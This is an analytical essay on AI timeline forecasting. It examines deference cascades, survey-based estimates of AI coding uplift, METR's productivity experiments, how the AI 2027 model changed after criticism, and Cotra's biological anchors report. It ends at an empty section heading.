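When people pass on conclusions without their evidence, one observation can be counted several times. Suppose four people all start at 50%. Alice has private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and announces 60%. Ben has no evidence, but trusts Alice and also announces 60%. Chloe hears both, assumes that each has separate evidence, and multiplies 1.5 by 1.5 to reach 69%. Dan hears all three, makes the same mistake and announces 84%, although the only evidence is still Alice's. If Alice then takes Dan's 84% as confirmation, she counts her own evidence twice.

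This is a deference cascade. They could have avoided it by publishing their independent impressions. Ben, Chloe and Dan would each have said 50%, and combining the four forecasts would have given 60%. Some AI forecasters deliberately publish figures close to their independent impressions for this reason. They can't fully separate those impressions from other people's views, because years of conversations have shaped how they read the evidence.

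A forecaster can also publish both figures. If only the all-things-considered view is available, it helps to know how much of it came from other people. We can work this out for Kokotajlo's August forecast, but for few others.

### Kokotajlo's uplift calculation

The calculation starts with two surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported a median coding uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and a geometric mean of 4x in April 2026. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the AI Futures Project tracks uplift minus one, which rose from 0.25 to 3. That twelvefold increase is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or about one every two months.

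Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought this was too fast because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. They replaced its release date with the date when Anthropic's long-term trend would have reached the same ability. This lengthened the seven months to about 12.5 and the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

The surveys aren't very comparable. Anthropic picked the September respondents from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the project compared a median with a geometric mean. Small errors in the September figure also change the corrected doubling time substantially. Greenblatt summarised the same survey as a speed-up of 20–40%. Starting from 1.2x would give a corrected doubling time of 3.2 months, and 1.4x would give 4.3 months.

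Kokotajlo knew that staff probably exaggerated, but he replied that a constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the growth rate. This is correct if people overstate the gain from AI by the same factor each time. His own estimate of uplift in August was 2x, a gain of 1, while staff had reported a gain of 3 in April. If they had also overstated the gain threefold in September, their 1.25x was really about 1.08x, and the doubling time is still 3.5 months. But if the September figure was accurate and they only started exaggerating later, the gain had doubled just twice, from 0.25 to 1, and the doubling time would be a little over six months.

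He settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. That figure is between these two answers, so he could have defended it without deferring to anyone. Over the 4.25 doublings from 2x to 20x, it makes the simple model's date about six months later than the surveys' rate would.

Present uplift matters even more than the doubling time, as the same calculation shows for three starting values. The lowest is near the top of the 1.04x–1.2x range that Kokotajlo took from a METR experiment, and the highest is what Anthropic's staff reported.

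| Uplift in August 2026 | AC if the gain doubles every 3.5 months | AC if it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 |

If the doubling time is five months, someone who accepts the staff's estimate of current uplift gets a date 20 months earlier than someone who accepts METR's. The table's date for the lower estimate is probably too early, since someone who thinks uplift is only 1.2x might also expect it to grow more slowly.

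Kokotajlo's published AC median, which Lifland and colleagues gave as November 2027, came from the project's fuller model. In that model, growth in uplift speeds up as AC approaches, and the uplift method is combined with others that use revenue and time horizons. The simple model gives the same date with a doubling time of 3.5 months, but this is a coincidence. Deference on the doubling time affected one part of the fuller model, so we can't conclude that it delayed his published date by six months.

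METR's November report suggests that he had deferred in the wrong direction. It implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by much more than Kokotajlo's model had predicted or Greenblatt had expected. But overall progress and coding uplift are different quantities, and one surprise doesn't show that deferring was a bad policy.

### Do staff know how much AI helps them?

All of this depends on whether programmers can judge how much AI speeds up their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this. (Joel Becker, the lead author, is not the Becker of the network experiments.) The 16 participants were experienced programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours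 each, and a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they used it, they mostly worked with the editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

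Taking 20% less time is the same as working 1.25 times as fast. The programmers therefore reported the same uplift that Anthropic's staff would report in September 2025, but AI had slowed the programmers to about 0.84 times their normal speed. So skilled people can report a 1.25x uplift when AI isn't helping them, though this doesn't prove that AI was slowing Anthropic's staff, who had newer models and different work. Some of the machine learning experts worked at frontier AI companies, so access to unpublished models doesn't seem to have kept that group from making the same mistake.

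The programmers in the experiment knew their projects unusually well, and the projects had strict standards for code, so AI could help them less than it might help others. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned against concluding that AI was useless in other settings or that later models wouldn't help in this one.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time taken by 18% among the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% among the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). These reductions correspond to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x, the range that Kokotajlo used.

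By then, the experiment had become difficult to run. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so METR thinks its estimates are likely too low. It also called them very weak evidence of how much AI's help had increased.

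So the surveys are probably too high and the experiment too low. Another survey helps explain the gap. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. Both answers can be honest if people use AI for jobs that would previously have taken too long to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not have been needed.

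A forecaster cares about value, because finishing unimportant work quickly doesn't bring AGI closer. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed, and their gain in value was the same fraction of their gain in speed as in METR's survey, their 4x would mean a value uplift of about 1.6x to 2.5x. Kokotajlo's 2x is in the middle of that range, though the conversion is rough because it applies one group's results to another.

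METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected their answers because they knew about the 2025 experiment, they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. METR weakly favours the first explanation. It also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the finished work of only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

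The survey also has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many of the other respondents came from its staff's networks. The Anthropic surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, while the one for Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people. METR recommends asking managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become, since they might give less biased answers than the people doing the work.

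### How company leaders' predictions have turned out

Private testimony is hard to score, but company leaders have also made public predictions. Anthropic made the most ambitious one in March 2025, when it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields and able to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on their own. Jack Clark, a co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

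Redwood Research tried to make the prediction precise enough to score. Greenblatt reasoned that powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction fails. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

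Anthropic never gave a probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but Amodei has also used weaker words such as "could". Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant about 50%, and his own forecast was 6%. On those figures, success would be about eight times as probable under Anthropic's forecast as under Greenblatt's (0.50/0.06 ≈ 8.3), while failure would be only about 1.9 times as probable under Greenblatt's as under Anthropic's (0.94/0.50 ≈ 1.9). Success should therefore raise our opinion of Anthropic's judgement much more than failure should lower it.

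The prediction was still open in December 2026. Greenblatt had sketched the milestones to expect if Anthropic was right. Research engineers would be working 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September, and AI would be doing virtually all research engineering by December. Anthropic's staff reported a 4x speedup in April, which would put the company ahead of this schedule, but Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x in August would put it well behind. METR's November report made success by mid-2027 look more likely than 6%, but the AI Futures Project still expected even fully automated AI research to take until some time in 2027.

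Amodei's prediction about code is easier to judge. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it by about March 2026. Late in 2025, Greenblatt thought the 90% prediction hadn't come true, though he found the situation complicated. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that Claude had produced over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The 90% prediction was due by September 2025, so even at Anthropic it may have been more than eight months late.

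Greenblatt also doubts that the share of code that AI writes is worth forecasting. Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster even though AI was already writing perhaps most of their code. A programmer who accepts a thousand lines from AI and spends the afternoon correcting them raises that share without saving much time.

OpenAI did better against its own goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. That month it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the test, so its success is weaker evidence of foresight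 than a prediction checked by somebody else. A company can also direct staff and computing power towards its own target, which it can't do for a prediction about the whole economy.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored the forecasts of company leaders and several other groups. He concluded that things the leaders had expected within six months generally took six to 18, so they were slightly too optimistic, while most other forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. An outsider could correct for this by multiplying the wait that company leaders announce by between one and three. Anthropic's date of early 2027 for powerful AI would then become a range from early 2027 to the end of 2030. The AGI that Klein's sources expected within two to three years would arrive between early 2027 and early 2034.

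The upper ends of these ranges are very uncertain. Todd was scoring 18 months of progress, and nobody has yet been able to check whether forecasts several years ahead slip by the same proportion. An insider who expects a result in six months may already have seen most of the system that will produce it. A forecast for three years ahead depends much more on whether the trend continues, and insiders have little private information about that.

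## How criticism changed the AI 2027 timeline model

Anyone could download the code behind the dates in *AI 2027*, whereas outsiders usually can't check what company staff tell them about unreleased models. Readers soon found mistakes in the code, and Lifland moved his forecast later, partly because of them. However, the assumption that critics disliked most stayed in the model, and the largest share of the eventual shift to later dates came from a different part that got much less attention.

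### How the April 2025 model reached its dates

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a company would have a superhuman coder (SC), a more demanding milestone than Automated Coder. A company has an SC when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

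Their simpler method, time-horizon extension, began with METR's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Each forecaster chose the horizon that an SC would need and estimated when the trend would reach it. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time. Lifland thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, but he raised it to ten years to allow for differences between real work and METR's tests. Jurkovic's threshold is ten doublings from 15 minutes, and Lifland's is just over 16. If every doubling took 4.5 months, their middle estimate, the trend would reach Jurkovic's threshold around the end of 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031.

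The model then added about four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. It also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, which affected the forecast far more. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median inputs gave a superhuman coder in September 2028 even if every doubling took the same amount of time. Without the research speed-up, the same inputs give roughly July 2031.

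Lifland had more trust in the second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR, and estimated when AI would match the best human given eight hours per task. It then added time for everything such an AI would still lack. Lifland allowed 18 months for progress to month-long tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, about 3 for handling several projects at once and learning a company's specialised work, 7 for speed and cost, and 5.5 for anything he had forgotten. These add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. The model then shortened this total to account for AI helping with the research.

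The first detailed disagreement with the dates came from FutureSearch, whose forecasters co-wrote the document. Adding up their medians in the same way gives about 75 months, compared with about 33 for Jurkovic's. They expected much more trouble with missing feedback and large codebases. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explained why FutureSearch's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2033, when Jurkovic's was 2028 and Lifland's 2030.

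*Comments on AI 2027* objected to the whole method, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply accepted the warning, but argued that the gap between earlier benchmarks and what a superhuman coder needs had been more obvious. FutureSearch allowed almost 15 months for forgotten gaps, nearly three times as long as Lifland, and nobody had data to settle which estimate was right.

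### Fitting infinitely many doublings into 50 months

In both methods, the time horizon could grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, before counting any help from AI.

Suppose the first doubling takes five months. The second then takes 4.5, the third 4.05, and n doublings take

5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

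As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 50 months and never passes it.

| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months at a constant 5 per doubling | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 working months | 50 | 33 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 100 | 44 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 150 | 48 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 50 |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the model, the limit is 45 months, or December 2028 counting from March 2025. Lifland's ten-year threshold would arrive in about April 2028 instead of spring 2031, even with no help from AI.

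In the comments on the December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project argued for the possibility of an infinite horizon by pointing readers to a toy model in which humans and AI both make steady progress on a task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI starts 10 points ahead and gains 1 point an hour, while a human gains 2. The human catches up after 10/(2 − 1) = 10 hours, so the AI is the better choice only for shorter tasks. If the AI's rate rises to 1.5, the human needs 20 hours. If it rises by the same amount again, to 2, the human never catches up and the horizon is infinite.

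A reader with a physics background wasn't persuaded, arguing that nobody does more than about ten years of uninterrupted programming in a career, so an AI could be superhuman with a finite horizon and keep improving exponentially after that. Kokotajlo replied that combining exponential growth with a lower requirement for automated coding was reasonable and that the model allowed it. The two choices have to go together, because an exponential trend with a requirement of many years gives a much later date than the reader was arguing for.

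### What titotal found and the authors accepted

In mid-2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique of the AI 2027 timeline model that was almost as long as the model's own explanation. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication, and he and Kokotajlo later paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in their work. They made three main concessions.

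The first criticism was about a graph in *AI 2027* that illustrated the forecast with a rising curve of time horizons. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander later shared versions with newer AI systems added, but the model hadn't produced the curve. According to its caption, each doubling of the time horizon got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The original graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland plotted the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the graph misrepresented them. A new system landing close to the curve was therefore not evidence for the model.

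The AI 2027 forecasters also withdrew an argument for superexponential growth. They had written that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, and that correcting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. titotal pointed out that the correction would make it look less so. Suppose a company finishes one model in January 2023 and releases it seven months later, then finishes another in January 2025 and releases it after one month. Judged by release dates, two years of progress appear to have taken 18 months, which makes recent growth look faster than it was.

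The last concession was about RE-Bench. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland's middle estimate was that AI would master the benchmark after about 1.8 years, when its time horizon would be around 2.7 hours. But the time-horizon trend he used elsewhere reached about seven hours by then. titotal compared this to AI progress freezing for two years and then restarting. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the numbers were inconsistent and that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, which they had started building before METR published its time horizons.

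The forecasters also promised to explain more clearly that the runs labelled "exponential" still accelerated, because the model added AI's help with research on top of the exponential trend, and that they had chosen their RE-Bench dates by judgement after looking at a fitted curve. At first, titotal had accused them of leaving these dates out of the explanation, but then found them in a table and apologised.

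### What they rejected

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for an SC was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. A model that barely notices whether today's AI can do anything at all seems to be getting its date from the shape of the curve. Lifland's answer, in an appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic, was that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the chance of superexponential growth, because the argument for it is stronger at long horizons. This is reasonable, but the original code didn't do it. The user had to know to change both.

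The authors admitted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They still thought that longer horizons should get easier to extend, since an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over a hundred years of work needs few new skills to handle five hundred. titotal doubted this, because beginners can often get through a week's project by following tutorials, but a year's project needs experience. In a later comment, titotal added that the curve takes AI from thousand-year tasks to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks, which is too short a time for new computing power or data to explain the gain. This is a good objection to the curve as a description of AI progress, but it matters less for the forecast, which stops using the curve once a superhuman coder arrives. In most runs, that happens well before tasks reach those lengths.

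Titotal also disagreed with Lifland and Kokotajlo about how much a model should contain. METR's graph had 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well, each with three adjustable numbers. One curve reached an infinite task length by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. Titotal argued that a model with a dozen or more adjustable numbers could support almost any date. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they would rather estimate an important factor by judgement than leave it out, and that they knew of no better model.

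The AI 2027 authors' argument for using judgement was strongest on RE-Bench, where the data alone gave a worse answer than an informed guess. titotal had used a curve-fitting program to estimate the highest score AI could ever reach, and the result was about 0.5, roughly where AI already was. The authors saw no reason to take that ceiling seriously, since the benchmark's own reference solutions score 1.0.

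Some readers then criticised titotal's critique. One would have accepted the conclusion that 2027 was a bit less plausible than the authors thought, but objected to the claim that nobody should base life decisions on such models, because titotal offered no replacement and people have to decide on some basis. Another, habryka, argued that the authors had used the model only to check that a view they already held was not absurd, so refuting the model would not refute the view.

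Kokotajlo went through the history with Lifland and thought habryka was partly right but gave the model too little credit. The 2027 date had come from broader arguments and a crude early version of benchmarks-and-gaps, and the finished model later helped to change his median. This defends the scenario better than the model. If the authors' views shaped the model's inputs and the inputs also shaped their views, the model's agreement with the scenario is weak evidence for either.

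In February 2026, METR published a simpler alternative, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's newer model, and predicts that more than 99% of AI research and development will be automated in late 2032. That date falls between Lifland's medians at the time for Automated Coder and AGI. The milestones differ, but using about a quarter as many parameters evidently doesn't push the date back by decades.

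### What moved the dates

Lifland had begun correcting the model before titotal's critique appeared. In an update dated 7 May 2025, he thanked Peter Johnson for suggesting or inspiring every change.

| Method, with Lifland's inputs | Median for SC, April | Median for SC, May |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |

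The most important correction was for diminishing returns, which added 13 months to the first method's timeline and eight to the second's. The April version had assumed that if AI made research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, as though discoveries never became harder to make.

Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July because of corrections to the model and evidence that AI had slowed programmers down, according to the AI Futures Project's log. He didn't say how much of the two-year shift came from each cause, or how much of the correction was due to Johnson and how much to titotal. In their reply to titotal, the authors at first wrote that the critique would not move their median significantly. Lifland later edited the reply to say that the resulting changes plausibly would.

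The new model of December 2025 produced a bigger delay, putting full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model did, depending on whether it is compared with the old model's exponential or superexponential version. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year gap, which runs from January 2027 to December 2031 when every input is set to Lifland's median.

| Change | Approximate delay |
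|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before SC | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The rest came mostly from building the model differently. Kokotajlo wrote that month that he still intuitively expected earlier dates but was mostly relying on the model.

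Part of the two-year entry came from a coding error. The model was supposed to make uplift minus one grow exponentially, but the code made uplift itself grow exponentially. If uplift was 1.1x in 2025 and would be 8.5x when a superhuman coder arrived, the halfway value should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87, but the code produced √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. According to a note that Lifland and Jurkovic added in December, the error made the median about nine months too early.

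titotal had come very close to finding the error. Running the formula backwards, titotal found that it made progress in 2025 about two thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic thought AI tools had added only 3–30%. A commenter suggested separating human effort from AI's contribution and letting only the second grow exponentially, which is the formula the authors had meant to use. But their reply to titotal said they hadn't had time to look deeply into that section. They spent much more of it on superexponential growth, where neither side had decisive evidence.

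The December model also projected slower growth in computing power, another change listed in the table. *Comments on AI 2027* had earlier called the original assumptions about computing power and algorithms after 2028 implausible, because they let exponential growth continue at half its previous rate. Nothing shows that this critique led to the change.

The model kept superexponential growth, and Lifland came to favour it more. He told AXRP that he now gave it a probability of about 90%, with a wide range for its strength. He had estimated that strength partly by writing down how much harder each jump in task length seemed, before seeing the implications for the model, and partly by checking the fit to past data. He also called the shape of the curve one of the method's two biggest limitations. In December, switching to an exponential trend and changing nothing else delayed Kokotajlo's date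 for Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of four months, the date was 2030.

### Criticism with nothing to change

Gary Marcus described the scenario as fiction. Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland lists this in his log as a reason for a revision, and it is hard to see what they could have changed in response, since they had deliberately written a story and said that its details were unlikely. Johnson and titotal, by contrast, pointed to a formula, and anyone could rerun the model with a different one.

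Marcus could still be right. If today's AI lacks something essential that more training won't supply, every curve in the model is irrelevant, and a critic can say so without finding a bug. But to affect a forecast, he would have to say how likely this is, or what AI would be unable to do by a certain date without the missing ability. titotal's broad conclusion, that such forecasts perhaps shouldn't be taken very seriously, had no more visible effect on the dates than Marcus's did.

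General scepticism may have changed how the authors presented their work. During the argument over titotal's critique, a reader complained that people had mistaken intuitive choices for measured trends. Lifland was reluctant to add a disclaimer because he feared it would make some people dismiss the forecast entirely. In December 2025 the authors added one anyway, saying the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

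### What the reversal of April 2026 shows about the critics

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in April 2026 because they had new measurements and had seen better AI systems. None of their reasons relied on the coding error, the faulty graph or the assumption that discoveries never get harder, so the revision does not show that the critics were wrong about those mistakes.

The April 2025 model deserves some credit for its doubling time. It assumed 4.5 months when METR's long-run figure was seven, and titotal had complained that the estimate relied too heavily on recent growth that might be temporary. In April 2026, Lifland again used 4.5 months and Kokotajlo used four. A model can still combine a good input with a flawed formula, and errors that make its forecast too early can cancel others that make it too late.

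Kokotajlo had partly expected the reversal. In December he wrote that he had private information suggesting somewhat shorter timelines and expected his next update to move in that direction, but he didn't change his median. A predictable change in a median date isn't always a sign of a mistake, but his intuition and private information both suggested an earlier date, and he held back because of a model whose later dates came mostly from changes in its structure.

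The arrival of a superhuman coder (SC) in 2027 would be only weak evidence for the original model over the versions corrected in May 2025. The original model's time-horizon method, with a median of August 2027, gave somewhat more than a 50% chance of an SC by the end of that year, while the corrected versions gave roughly 25–40%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the original would probably be between 1.3 and a little over 2, which is far too low to outweigh a known error in its code.

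## Telling new evidence from social pressure

Critics of the model behind *AI 2027* argued mainly about formulas and data, but Ajeya Cotra's critics have asked whether the people around her had settled the date before she did any modelling. In 2020 she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that had about $20 billion and probably most of the money in the field, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Hers is the best-documented case for working out what social pressure would look like, because she has published her reasons and her doubts about them, and her critics and defenders have replied in detail.

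### The biological anchors report

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI. She defined this as software that would raise world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

Her method compares the computation a training run would need with the computation a developer could buy. Researchers count computation in FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 3 × 10²³ of them. The requirement falls as algorithms improve:

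FLOPs needed in year t = R × ½^((t − 2020)/h)

R is the number of FLOPs the training run would need with 2020 methods, and h is the number of years researchers take to halve it. The number of FLOPs a developer can buy is its budget multiplied by the FLOPs per dollar, and both grow. Transformative AI becomes affordable once the developer can buy as many FLOPs as the training run needs.

Nobody knew R, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors.

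| Anchor | Median FLOPs with 2020 methods |
|---|---|
| A human brain's computation while growing up | 10²⁸ |
| A brain-sized network that learns from short tasks | 10³¹ |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| A brain-sized network that learns from medium-length tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| A brain-sized network that learns from long tasks | 10³⁸ |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ |

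Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra put 90% of her probability on these anchors and the other 10% on the possibility that all of them were much too low. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own estimate was about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, objected in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that little about one can be inferred from the other, and that researchers would probably find a new approach before they had enough computing power for the brute-force one. In the essay, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy replies that a new approach would only reduce the computation needed, so the estimate is at least a soft upper limit. Yudkowsky concludes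 that the method provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. He separately claims, going by his own understanding of AI, that Cotra's dates were too late. He offered few dates himself, and the closest he came was a not entirely serious even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030.

In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The new approach that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, and AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, as Cotra had assumed. Her big mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms. Alexander used a comparison by John Crox, who found that effective compute (FLOPs adjusted for better algorithms) had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 3 to the actual growth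 and only about 1.3 to the growth she assumed.

Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match an old image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than general ability. A rough calculation shows how much of the error came from the paper and how much came from her. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at a factor of about 10¹².

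| Assumption about algorithms | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 1.3x | 3.6x | 21.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown's 1.7x | 4.7x | 18.0 |
| The later measurement, 3x | 8.3x | 13.1 |
| 3x, with the other growth rates corrected too | 10.7x | 11.7 |

Cotra's own adjustment explains about three and a half of the ten years between the first row and the last, and the paper's slow figure explains about five. Her full model gives later dates than the table because it limits how far algorithms can improve and has spending grow more slowly in later years. When Crox put the newer growth rates into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

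### Cotra's revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated the likelihood ratio as (0.35/0.65)/(0.15/0.85) ≈ 3. She attributed little of the change to news and described most of it as "updates made from thinking about things more and talking about them with people".

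The most important change was that she no longer thought AI would have to automate science in general before it transformed the world. Automating AI research might be enough. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made their research ten times as fast would cut that to one year. She thanked Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano for discussing this argument with her. The argument also lowered her bar for transformative AI, so part of the ten-year shift came from picturing an easier milestone.

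Other changes were more factual. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten, equivalent to about 1.8 years of growth at 3.6-fold a year. Progress on some benchmarks had also beaten forecasters' expectations. Other evidence favored later dates. New research on scaling implied that a model of a given size needed more training data than she had assumed, and companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products.

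Before her critics wrote about social pressure, Cotra suspected that it was biasing her timelines. A large revision would make her old view look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to revise too little. But most of her friends felt instinctively that AI was coming soon, and her decision to work on AI risk looked better if they were right. For two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late. Hardly anyone had told her they were too early, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have said so if she had asked. She wrote that she didn't know what to do about these biases.

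She later shortened her timeline again, in a comment on another researcher's forecast. One reader calculated that her probabilities of arrival by 2028, and by 2031 or 2032, were now about five times those of the 2020 model, though for a considerably easier milestone.

### Had the people around her already chosen the date?

In a comment on Alexander's article, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that social pressure and the general mood had more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance. He thought that if she had got the rate of algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted some other input until the date looked reasonable again. He meant ordinary motivated reasoning and said he wasn't accusing her of deceiving anyone. His evidence was that her 2022 revision went in the same direction as the mood, though she attributed it mostly to thinking and talking. He saw the same pattern in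 Joe Carlsmith, whose report for Open Philanthropy had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at only 5% and who later raised his estimate. Ngo acknowledged that both had revised their estimates before the largest change in mood, which came with ChatGPT.

Alexander replied that he had considered this and come to believe it less. He argued that Cotra had little room to choose a different number, because the study she used was the only one of its kind, and that almost everything else in the model was about right. Even if she had adjusted the study's figure upwards, he said, her date would still have been far too late. Ngo answered that Cotra's 2022 post lists about five changes that shorten her timelines, and that none of them simply raises the rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020.

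The direction of her revision is weak evidence that she was following her friends. By 2022 there were good reasons to move earlier, so an honest forecaster would probably have moved earlier too. If we guess that someone following the evidence had a 70% chance of doing so and someone following her friends had a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3.

Ngo was right that she had room to choose. Hernandez and Brown had also reported faster progress for some newer kinds of AI, including transformers, the design behind GPT-3. Alexander's table of growth rates leaves out the tenfold error in the price of computation in 2020. She could have reached an earlier date, but that doesn't mean she avoided it to please anyone. Ngo himself called the social explanation "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

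Social pressure can also be used to explain almost any forecast. Another reader of Alexander's article used to think that people predicted early dates because they wanted to live to see AGI, but came to believe that the bias was towards later dates. If a forecast of 2030 can be explained by wishful thinking and one of 2050 by a wish to seem respectable, we need separate evidence of whether the pressure favoured earlier or later dates. In Cotra's case, it may have favoured later dates in 2020 and earlier ones in 2022, because she was hearing from different people.

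Kokotajlo's experience with the same spreadsheet supports Ngo's point about freedom. He recalls going through it when it came out, changing each input to what he believed, and getting a median of about 2030. This may help explain why the forecast in his log fell from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, a change he gave no reason for there. The 2030 entry is from November, two months after Cotra posted her draft.

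Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo why, if the method could produce either 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the inputs followed. Kokotajlo replied that he thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe and said his intuitions still played a central role. Our only evidence for the order of events is his memory of them about five years later.

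### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

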